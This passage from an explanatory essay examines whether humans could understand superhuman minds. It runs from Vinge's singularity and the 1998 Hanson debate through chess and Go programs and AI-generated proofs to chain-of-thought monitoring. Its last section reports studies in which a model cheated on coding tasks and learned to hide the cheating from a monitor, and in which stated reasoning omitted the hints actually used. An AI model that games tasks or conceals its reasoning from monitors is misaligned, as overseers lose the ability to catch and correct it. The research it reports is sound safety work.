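Amplifying human intelligence doesn't guarantee that people will understand their successors, either. Kurzweil expected people who merged with machines to keep pace with a more complex world. Vinge argued that a mind could not live for ever at the same capacity, because after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop". It would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had grown enough, with the person it had once been. On this view, a person might become a successor that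 their earlier self could not understand.

### How the singularity might fail to happen

Although Vinge spoke of the singularity as inevitable, he took seriously the possibility that it would not happen. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) told an audience interested in planning for the next ten thousand years that a singularity would make long-term thinking impractical. He therefore described futures without one.

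In these futures programmers never learn to write the software. Ever larger projects fail, some so badly that their owners have to abandon them. Demand for faster computers falls because nobody can use them properly, and manufacturers slow down even though physics would allow further progress. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams. In 2040, ageing enthusiasts wander around retirement homes asking what happened to the singularity.

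He had already described software complexity, in his 2003 notes, as the strongest argument against a singularity. He offered a half-serious law, on which the greatest possible effectiveness of software, E, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, H:

E = k·log H

Every doubling of H then adds the same amount to E, so if hardware improves exponentially, software improves linearly. That would rule out a runaway, but it would not keep machines below the human level, because steady linear growth eventually passes any fixed level. The Age of Failed Dreams therefore also requires hardware to stall.

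The 2003 notes list two trends to watch: progress with large software projects, and the use of biological methods on massively parallel computers. The second proved decisive, because training large neural networks avoided much of the software problem. Vinge's explanation for failure now looks much weaker than it did in 2007, but he deserves credit for saying where the solution might come from.

Vinge sketched three possible histories in which the singularity does not happen. In one, nuclear confrontation returns and ends in "one bad afternoon" from which humanity never recovers. In another, a smaller population enjoys a long golden age of education and longer lives. The third, which he thought more plausible than the golden age, is a cycle of disasters and recoveries. He urged people to build self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance. He still considered the singularity the most likely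 non-catastrophic outcome, though he had said in 2005 that it could itself be catastrophic.

### What the machines would want

Vinge writes far more about what superhuman minds could do than about what they would try to do. In 1993 he thought the era after people could be "pretty bad", with physical extinction as one possibility and perhaps not the most frightening. He again used the treatment of animals as a comparison. The new world might still have jobs for minds of roughly human ability, and their makers might shape them to care about a single task with a dedication that would now put a person in a mental hospital. All of this could happen without the superhuman minds hating anyone.

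Vinge looked for hope in a "Meta-Golden Rule": treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He remembered Good proposing it but could never find the source. He called it a wonderful idea but conceded that most of his friends didn't believe it, since it was hard to say what a powerful mind would gain by obeying. He offered no way of building the rule into a machine.

Vinge was more optimistic in a 2007 talk. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, he doubted that AIs would exterminate humanity, because they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup that could work without massive networks. When someone asked how long the machines might be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, he answered, perhaps as a joke, "About four hours." His reason for optimism is a prediction about minds that he claimed humans would not understand, and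 it assumes that they would want to protect themselves. It is also limited comfort, because AIs could keep a human backup without keeping many people or treating them well.

Vinge ended his 1993 essay by suggesting that the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil". He argued that this frame assumes separate, unchanging minds with limited communication between them, while the new minds would merge and divide. He still expected some ethics to apply, perhaps including rules that distinguish self from others by how much information passes between them. Such minds might well need new ideas about promises, blame or identity. But the people alive during the transition would still be separate minds, and killing them would be wrong in the ordinary sense.

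## The 1998 debate on understanding superhuman minds

Vinge's comparison of people with animals persuaded some of his readers that it was useless to guess what superhuman minds would be like. Robin Hanson thought this was a mistake, and in 1998 he organised a debate about it. Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that people seldom examined any one idea properly. He therefore asked 34 people, including I. J. Good, to comment on Vinge's version alone. Good did not comment, but thirteen others did, and Vinge replied to each of them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to overcome human limits with technology. Eight of the comments later appeared in a book chapter, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick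 and colleagues, 2013).

Unlike the audiences Vinge was used to, these commenters mostly accepted that a machine could match a human mind. They objected most often to his claim that people could know nothing about minds greater than their own.

### Four meanings of "unknowable"

Vinge had described an "opaque wall across the future", beyond which things were "completely unknowable". This could mean at least four things:

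1. People cannot predict the particular acts of a superhuman mind.
2. People cannot predict the result of those acts.
3. People cannot grasp the mind's reasons, even when someone explains them.
4. People can grasp the reasons, but not in time to do anything about them.

Any of these can be true without the others. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses without knowing what caused them. Historians can give a good explanation of a war that nobody predicted. Investigators usually find out why an aircraft crashed, but too late to help the passengers.

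Some of the disagreements in the 1998 debate arose because the participants did not separate the four versions. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", so he argued about the first two. Hanson was mainly concerned with the third. A person could agree with both and still worry about the fourth.

### Why goldfish do not understand people

Hanson summed up Vinge's view as the claim that people would understand posthumans no better than goldfish understand people. He thought this assumed that creatures can be ranked by intelligence and that none can understand one ranked much higher. In his view, a creature's ability to understand other minds depends on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds in general. Goldfish apparently can't think abstractly, but people can because they have language, and they also have several sciences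 of the mind.

Hanson supported this with a distinction from the theory of computation between systems that can express only a narrow range of things and general systems that can eventually compute a huge range of results. He put animals in the narrow group and people in the general one, along with some very stupid computer programs, which he said could understand almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail. He allowed that the best account of future minds might need new concepts, but he saw no reason why people could not invent or learn them. As an example, he pointed to how much physicists had found out about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

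Damien Sullivan went further than this and thought that people could act as universal computers, machines that can run any program given enough time and memory. A superhuman mind would then differ from a human one as a newer computer differs from an older one, rather than as a computer differs from a wristwatch. It might find today's hardest theorems obvious, but a patient person could still reach them by a longer route. He admitted that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold, and that he might never find out if he was wrong.

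This is a good answer to the goldfish comparison, but "understand" is a weak word when applied to a universal computer. A laptop can simulate the weather without understanding it in any useful sense. A person with a pencil could likewise check a machine's reasoning one step at a time. Checking a trillion steps at one per second would take about 32,000 years, and the person might still have no idea what the steps were for.

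People normally avoid this by learning a summary. For example, they understand a computer through a few general principles, without following each transistor. So the third version depends on whether a superhuman mind's reasons have summaries short enough for people to learn. Many probably do, since good scientific ideas have tended to simplify what came before. Some might not, and the generality of human thought doesn't guarantee that they do.

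Hanson also replied that humanity as a whole has no fixed limit on the complexity it can handle, because groups of people already understand and manage things that no single member could. This is true of building aircraft, but it helps less when somebody has to decide whether to trust a machine's advice, because parts of the explanation would be spread across thousands of people and someone would have to put them together.

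Time is a more serious problem than generality. *Re: The Singularity*, a post to the Extropians list from that July, compared people studying a superintelligence to an 8086, an Intel processor from the 1970s, trying to break codes that a far newer chip changed every day. According to the post, the old chip's results might be obsolete when they came but would still count as understanding. If each code takes the old chip a month, then after a year it has broken 12 codes out of 365, and the newest message it can read is at least a month old. A historian might be content with that, but it would not help someone trying to intervene. Sullivan also granted that minds a thousand times faster than human ones might "swamp us all", though he thought people at the front of technical progress would probably keep up.

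### What insects get right

Hal Finney drew a different conclusion from the animal comparison. People sometimes say a posthuman will be to a human as a human is to an insect. Finney pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand people isn't very informative. He thought it made more sense to ask whether their instincts, which amount to a crude model of the world, work when they meet a person.

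Finney argued that insects can often predict some of what people will do. A butterfly flies away from large animals, which is the right response to people because some of them try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches live off people very successfully without knowing anything about human plans. Finney concluded that people might be as ants to a posthuman mind and still predict some of what it would do, at the level of detail that people could handle.

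His examples show that some prediction is possible even across an enormous difference in intelligence. But he chose insects that are doing well. A butterfly's instincts make it avoid a hand but don't protect it from insecticide or the ploughing of its meadow, which kill far more butterflies than collectors do. Its model of human behaviour fails when people do something new, and superhuman minds would presumably do many new things.

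Insects also got their instincts through many generations of natural selection, which killed the ones that reacted badly. People would not want to copy that process. Cockroaches as a group can survive a bad prediction because they are numerous and breed quickly. People have the advantage of being able to learn from an argument or an experiment instead, but they are a single species, and a bad prediction could wipe them out.

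### Predicting from values

Nick Bostrom divided Vinge's idea into three claims, which he called Verticality (very fast progress), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He thought the first two could be true and the third false. He also pointed out that if Unpredictability is true and people can know nothing about the world after the singularity, they can't know how their present actions would affect it and have no reason to try to make it go well.

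The objection doesn't show that the strong claim is false, since people may really be helpless. But it does work against anyone who holds the claim and also gives advice, as Vinge did when he recommended amplifying human intelligence as the safer path. That advice makes sense only if people can foresee, at least slightly, that one path will turn out better than another. A little foresight is enough to justify some effort. If preparation raised the chance of survival from 50% to 51%, it would be well worth doing.

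Bostrom thought people could foresee much more than that. A superintelligence would probably spread through space in a growing sphere, at a large fraction of the speed of light. If several competed, economic theory would help predict their behaviour. Above all, he thought anyone who knew a superintelligence's values would know roughly where the world was heading, since it would use its very advanced technology to make the world fit those values. He called this the track hypothesis, because history would run along one of a small number of tracks, each ending in the state that best satisfies some value.

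He did not expect a machine to give up its basic values for nobler ones just because it was intelligent. He could imagine a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, although he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build it. Nobody could follow the engineering of such a machine, but it would be easy to predict that it would make park benches.

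Bostrom acknowledged that people could know a machine wants as much pleasure as possible without knowing what physical arrangement would produce that pleasure or what it would feel like. He accepted that in this sense posthumans might be as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish.

The weak point in Bostrom's argument is how forecasters would learn a superintelligence's values. He expected the first superintelligence to share its makers' values unless somebody made a serious mistake, so forecasters needed only to work out who the makers would be and what they wanted. He gave no reason to think that serious mistakes would be rare, and if they are common, forecasters using his method will predict what the makers hoped for instead of what they will get. Another commenter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, did not accept that a superintelligence should have its makers' values. At the time he thought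 it a very bad idea to give an AI fixed goals, and he expected superintelligent minds to be better than people at working out what was ultimately good, which contradicted Bostrom's prediction.

Nielsen offered a kind of prediction that doesn't depend on values. He pointed out that a useful prediction need not be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. Nielsen then looked for things that no mind could do, however intelligent, such as sending signals faster than light or building a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Two groups of researchers showed in 1982 that such copying is impossible, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people can keep discovering limits on superhuman minds without ever meeting one.

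Vinge agreed that these were clear goals that nobody could reach. They are enough to refute the claim that things are "completely" unknowable, but they help little with what most people would want to know, such as whether the machines would cure everyone or kill them, since the speed of light would be the same either way. Nielsen himself was unsure whether anyone could say much about politics or economics after such machines arrived, given how badly people already forecast both.

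### Vinge's retreat

Anders Sandberg had complained that people ended discussions by saying that nobody could predict anything after the singularity, much as a believer might end one by saying "It is the Will of God". He thought this also made people feel helpless. Hanson and the writer Damien Broderick both quoted the remark, which is Sandberg's best-known contribution to the debate. Hanson added that some of Vinge's fans scolded anyone who tried to analyse the subject, and he asked Vinge to scold them back.

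Sandberg objects to people using the claim to end discussion, but the claim may still be true. He was right to be suspicious, though, because people who say that nothing can be predicted usually go on to predict a paradise or an extinction.

Vinge replied to Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the view that a mind with human abilities could understand higher ones in a general way, though his intuition still favored the strong claim. He also said that he liked speculating about superhumans, and that in a soft takeoff such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". He reduced his position to what he called the mild form of the claim, which he still thought very credible. It held that the creation of superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that its existence would then lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable"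 than those of the past.

Vinge also described a superhuman mind that people might find fairly easy to imagine. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and the conscious part works with what it receives from the rest. A superhuman mind might work the same way, with a conscious part no deeper than a person's and extraordinarily good unconscious "intuition." He said he had come to find this sort of mind more plausible over the previous five or ten years.

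A chess master who is asked why she moved a pawn will sometimes say only that the move looked right. Similarly, if all of a superhuman's best ideas came from intuition, its conscious part might be friendly and willing to talk but have no reasons to give. The third version of the claim would then be true for an unexpected reason, since the superhuman itself would not know the explanation.

Hanson wrote on 7 September that Vinge had mostly convinced him he did not mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson found the milder wording hard to object to and turned to Vinge's timing, where he thought they really disagreed. Nine days later Vinge repeated his two points on the mailing list without defending the timing. Hanson gave up, concluding that, as far as he could tell, Vinge's singularity meant only that "big changes will come when we get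 superhumans".

That was a little unfair, because Vinge had said the changes would be harder to understand as well as big. Still, the mild claim is not very different from what has already happened. Quantum mechanics is harder to understand than the steam engine, and nobody calls the 1920s a singularity. The argument depends on the word "qualitatively". On 19 September Vinge tried to explain the difference, after Michael Lorrey had argued on the list that the singularity was really a horizon, which moves away as people become more intelligent. Vinge agreed that it might look like that to someone who was becoming superhuman. But he thought people had been flexible enough to get past earlier horizons, whereas the coming change would be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He added that a child is in some sense an enhanced embryo, yet the change is so great that it seems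 odd to say the embryo has simply moved on to better things.

By then, participants had drawn analogies to goldfish, insects, chimpanzees, bacteria and embryos. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky complained that people were either arguing about how a specific AI would work, which was about something real, or "battling analogies", which nobody could ever settle. Mitchell Porter ended the discussion by announcing that he had listed the possibilities, flipped a coin, and could confirm that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible.

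### Vingean uncertainty

Yudkowsky later worked out a more precise answer than any of the analogies. He started from the event horizon school's point that only an equally good player could foresee the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers therefore had to give up the ability to predict its moves when they made it better at chess than themselves, but they still knew that it would try to win and would probably succeed. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky published much of his work on AI alignment, names this state of mind. The more capable a person thinks an agent is, the less sure she is of its next action and the more sure she is of the outcome.

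Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on this. In the Elo system, which chess federations use in slightly different forms, a player rated D points above her opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With D = 400, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should collect about 91 points. If no games are drawn, her chance of winning most of the games in a ten-game match is about 99.9%.

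Her opponent can make this forecast without being able to predict her play. He will guess some moves, such as an obvious recapture. But if he is right half the time, which would be quite good, his chance of predicting all her moves in a 40-move game is about one in a trillion.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* contains a similar puzzle. He was too weak a chess player to tell the world champion Garry Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster. In any given position he would predict the same move for both men, the one that looked best to Yudkowsky himself. His belief that Kasparov was more skilled still had content, because it led him to expect that Kasparov would win.

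A reader objected, in LessWrong's *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, that coin tosses also combine unpredictable steps with a predictable result. Nobody can predict one toss of a fair coin, but anyone can predict that about half of a long series will be heads, and a coin isn't intelligent. This is a fair point against treating that combination as a sign of intelligence. However, the forecast for the coin comes entirely from the odds of the single tosses, while the forecast for the chess game doesn't come from the odds of the single moves.

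Arbital shows this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a person writes down how likely he thinks each legal move is. If he has no idea, he can give 5% to each of 20 moves. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using those probabilities. At every turn he has the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance of beating RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he worries that he has missed something, but he is pleased if RandomBlue makes the same move.

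So Yudkowsky accepts the first version of the incomprehension claim and rejects the second, at least when people know the agent's goal. The third and fourth are separate, since a player can be quite sure of losing to Deep Blue whether or not he could ever understand why.

Chess is simpler than the world, so the forecast of success may not carry over so well. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a beginner can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Outside a game there are no such limits, and people may not even be able to list the possibilities. In Yudkowsky's example, an eleventh-century householder who wants a cooler house would understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls. If he saw a drawing of an air conditioner, without an explanation or demonstration, he would not recognise it as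 a solution, because he doesn't know the physics. He could presumably learn it, so this is still weaker than the third version of the claim. Noughts and crosses is at the other extreme, because people already know the best moves and no mind can do better than draw against them.

Greater skill also has less effect where tiny errors grow. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* describes how a small error in a pinball's path grows each time the ball hits a round bumper. If each collision multiplied the error by ten, a ball that was off by a thousandth of a millimetre would be off by a metre after six collisions. Greater intelligence can't remove an error in the first measurement. But a pinball player can use the flippers to correct the ball's path whenever it comes back, so good players still beat bad ones. An agent that can keep making corrections may get the result it wants even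 when nobody, including the agent, could have predicted how.

### When nobody knows the goal

The figure of 0.91 depends on the stronger player's wanting to win. People rarely mention this, because in a tournament it goes without saying. But a strong player might be letting a child win, or she might have bet on her opponent. Suppose that she is exactly as good at losing on purpose as she is at winning. (She is probably better at it, since losing is easier.) If the chance that she is trying to win is q, her expected score is

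qE + (1 − q)(1 − E)

| Rating advantage | Certainly trying to win | 90% likely to be trying to win | 50% likely to be trying to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

When a player's goal is known, her result becomes easier to predict as her skill increases. If there is a 10% chance that she wants to lose, her expected score can't exceed 0.90, however skilled she is. If she is equally likely to want to win or lose, her rating doesn't help predict her score.

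With an advantage of 800 points, what the player wants practically decides the result before the first move. A spectator who doesn't know what she wants can only guess, which is why the last column shows 0.50 even though the games aren't close. Not knowing her goal matters more when she is more skilled, because a strong player who wanted to lose would not win by accident, as a weak one might.

Bostrom's argument had the same gap. His forecast of a universe full of park benches is reliable if the machine wants park benches. If its makers only think it does, they are in the spectator's position, and the second version of the incomprehension claim is true for them. The machine need not be deeply mysterious for this to happen, since all they lack is knowledge of what it wants.

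People might still work out part of the answer. An Arbital article gives the example of someone finding a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. Its hard metal pipes and superconducting cables would suggest that its builders wanted it to keep its shape and move energy efficiently, whatever the energy was for. The article connects this with instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means. In chess, a player who wants to win and one who wants to make the game last will both usually protect the queen, but one who wants to lose will give it away. So people can make some predictions when they are uncertain of an agent's goal, but only where its possible goals would lead to the same behavior.

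Arbital also suggests looking at what an agent's past actions have led to. If they keep leading to the same outcome, that outcome is probably the goal, and the agent will probably bring it about again. This is sensible as long as the agent gains nothing by misleading the observer. A chess hustler, for example, loses the first few games on purpose while the stakes are low, then suggests playing for real money. An opponent who judged him by his results would be confident of winning the next game.

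## What people can follow in superhuman games and mathematics

Several systems now surpass every human at one kind of task, so people can use them to test parts of the incomprehension claim. Participants in the 1998 debate had to argue from analogies to goldfish and butterflies. Chess is the easiest place to test whether people can learn from a stronger mind, because researchers know the program's goal, can replay any position and can grade its moves, and the program has no reason to lose on purpose.

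### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether it had found ideas that human players lacked, and whether people could learn them.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, meaning a pattern in the numbers it computes while it evaluates a position. They found these patterns by comparing the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had examined and rejected. They then discarded concepts that already seemed to be present in human games. To test whether the remaining concepts could be taught, they trained a weaker version of the network on examples of each one, and kept the concept only if that version then played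 more like AlphaZero.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. They worked alone at first, then saw what AlphaZero would have played, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

This is evidence against the claim that people cannot grasp a superior mind's reasons even with help, but it is limited. Only four players took part, and no comparison group studied ordinary good moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The teaching test is a more important limitation, because it removed in advance anything a weaker network could not learn. The study shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero learned, but it does not show how much. A grandmaster who finds the right move may also have developed a feel for such positions without being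 able to explain it, much like the intuitive superhuman Vinge imagined.

### Go players learn from programs and beat one

In March 2016 another DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to some commentators. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in ten thousand. People could not predict the particular moves of a superhuman Go player, but they could study them afterwards.

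*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong program to grade more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played more moves not found in earlier records, and these new moves were more often good. Some of the improvement may come from memorization, since a player can learn an opening from a program by heart without knowing why it works. Even so, professionals have been able to use a good deal of what the programs found.

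In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it. Its most effective strategy was to let KataGo form a large ring of connected stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

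Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, learned the trick. In 2023 he won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play. If the program was 800 Elo points stronger than Pelrine, the rating formula gives him an expected score of about 0.15 out of 15.

The program's goal throughout was to win, so uncertainty about its goal cannot explain the failed forecast. A rating summarises results against ordinary opponents, and Pelrine did not play like an ordinary opponent. Vingean uncertainty combines doubt about which moves a strong agent will make with confidence that it will succeed. Even when people know the agent's goal, that confidence is therefore justified only if nobody has found a serious blind spot in the agent.

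Pelrine's wins may encourage anyone who hopes to contain a superhuman system, and the weakness he exploited was easy to understand once someone had pointed it out. But finding it took a computer search, and newly trained attackers still won after later attempts to remove it through training. A system that people trust with something more important than Go might have a similar weakness that nobody has looked for.

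### Checking a proof and understanding it

In mathematics, a person or a machine can write a proof in the programming language Lean, precisely enough for a computer to check every step. People can then be confident that a theorem is true before they understand why.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The company's statement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), says that about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found such a flow within 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce a proof in Lean. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that the result covers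 the versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid, whereas most people mean the versions without one when they refer to the problem.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians mostly believe the result because the Lean code runs as it should. Two weeks after the 166-page paper was released, they had learned very little from it. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it was very difficult to get any human understanding out of the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine.

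So far, the proof seems hard to follow more because it is badly written than because its ideas are beyond human understanding. OpenAI can describe the solution in a few sentences. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti, and the terms in the equation grow enormous but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singular flows by combining infinitely many smooth layers but had not managed to keep the force smooth as well. Specialists therefore already knew much of the approach, and Gómez-Serrano thought the paper could be useful after serious rewriting.

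Lean's approval also covers less than it might seem to. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

and asked it to write the argument in Lean. Their proof deliberately used the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 these give −1, while the original expression gives 1. The model returned a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the argument that the model was supposed to translate is still wrong.

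Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper relies on four extra derivatives of a function (the number measures how smooth the function must be), while the closest Lean theorem needs five and reaches its conclusion through a different sum. Elsewhere, both the estimate and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians are studying one proof to learn why the theorem is true, while their confidence in the theorem comes from the other.

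Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical prose. This result concerns all possible texts, and people can still compare one paper with one piece of code. People already use machines to check a machine's work. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which found the missing derivative in under three and a half minutes.

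Someone also has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one people cared about. In October OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, and described this as part of another Millennium problem. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who later released the Lean code with their own assessment. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes. Woit is a severe critic of hype in physics, and others may judge the result more favorably. Running the code again won't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the proved statement amounts to.

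### More proofs than readers

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. They belong to 372 families of related results, and the company had given its model about 4,000 problems (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean versions of the problems matched the originals.

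OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one proof and reports that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal in advanced mathematics.

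Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable. He worried about serious errors in the majority that had no Lean proof, and he wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that the model had failed to solve. That request is reasonable, since Leech and colleagues calculate a success rate of about 9%, against 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, and outsiders can't work out what the model is bad at from its successes alone.

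Mathematicians disagree about how readable the manuscripts are. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, while Hector Pasten in Chile thought the ones he had seen were better at citing other people's work. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

Mathematicians can also use a result before they understand its proof. *FT* (2026), 72news.ru's Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article, reports that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture removed technical difficulties from the work of the number theorist Dongryul Kim, by his own account, but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. The summary adds that the proof had not yet passed checking in late November.

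The speed of production makes the results even harder to follow. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. At a week per manuscript, one specialist would need nearly 14 years to read all 722. Mathematicians can divide the work, but only a few people are qualified to judge any one paper.

So the mathematical evidence supports the claim that people can't follow superhuman reasoning in time more than the claim that they can't follow it at all. A delay of several years does little harm in pure mathematics. It would matter more if an AI company had to understand a proposed change to its next model before training it, while its competitors went ahead without understanding theirs.

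An even longer proof appeared in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he released 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper. The next day a group of independent mathematicians said that several proof checkers had confirmed every step. Reading the proof at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take a person 16 years.

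Nobody knows yet whether the proof has a summary short enough to learn. Most of its lines may be routine, with a few good ideas among them. Mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If his proof holds up, the theorem has at least one explanation short enough for a human to find.

The forecasts had a mixed record. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann Hypothesis was true, but the proof came earlier than expected. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. In computer science, OpenAI claims to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on the speed of algorithms that researchers had long assumed to be true. If the disproof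 survives checking, people will have predicted the result wrongly even though they knew exactly what question the model was trying to answer.

### Reading a language model's reasons

In chess, Go and Lean, people can rely on a verdict the system can't change. The rules determine who won, and the checker tests whether a step is valid. A general system also has to answer questions with no such check, such as whether a company's safety plan is adequate. Its goals are also less certain. AlphaZero was trying to win games, and misleading the grandmasters about its moves would not have helped it do so. A general system that wanted something its makers would object to might gain a lot from a convincing but false explanation. People therefore need some way to find out its actual reasons.

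Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that this text offers a valuable but fragile chance to catch harmful intentions. On a difficult task, a model may have to write its steps down because it has nowhere else to keep them. But heavy training that rewards only results could make the text drift away from ordinary language. Training a model to have acceptable-looking thoughts could teach it to hide the others, and future models might reason without words.

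In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker model to catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks. The monitor did much better when it could read the stronger model's chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions. They then trained the stronger model with a penalty for writing about cheating. With enough of this training, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

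Chains of thought can also be incomplete when nobody has trained a model to hide anything. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the hint appeared in its chain of thought only about a quarter of the time. OpenAI has since reported that monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra, the kind of loss the position paper had warned about.

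Even honest text can be too long to read. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million messages to one another. At ten seconds a message, someone reading day and night would need about ten months. Investigators can search such records after something has gone wrong, as they did after the July attack on Hugging Face, but that is too late to prevent it. Outsiders have less to examine for the October manuscripts. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, which Leech and colleagues say the company wrongly calls "reasoning traces".

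Interpretability research tries to examine the computation inside a network instead of relying on the text it produces. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates the size of the answer while another determines that it must end in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

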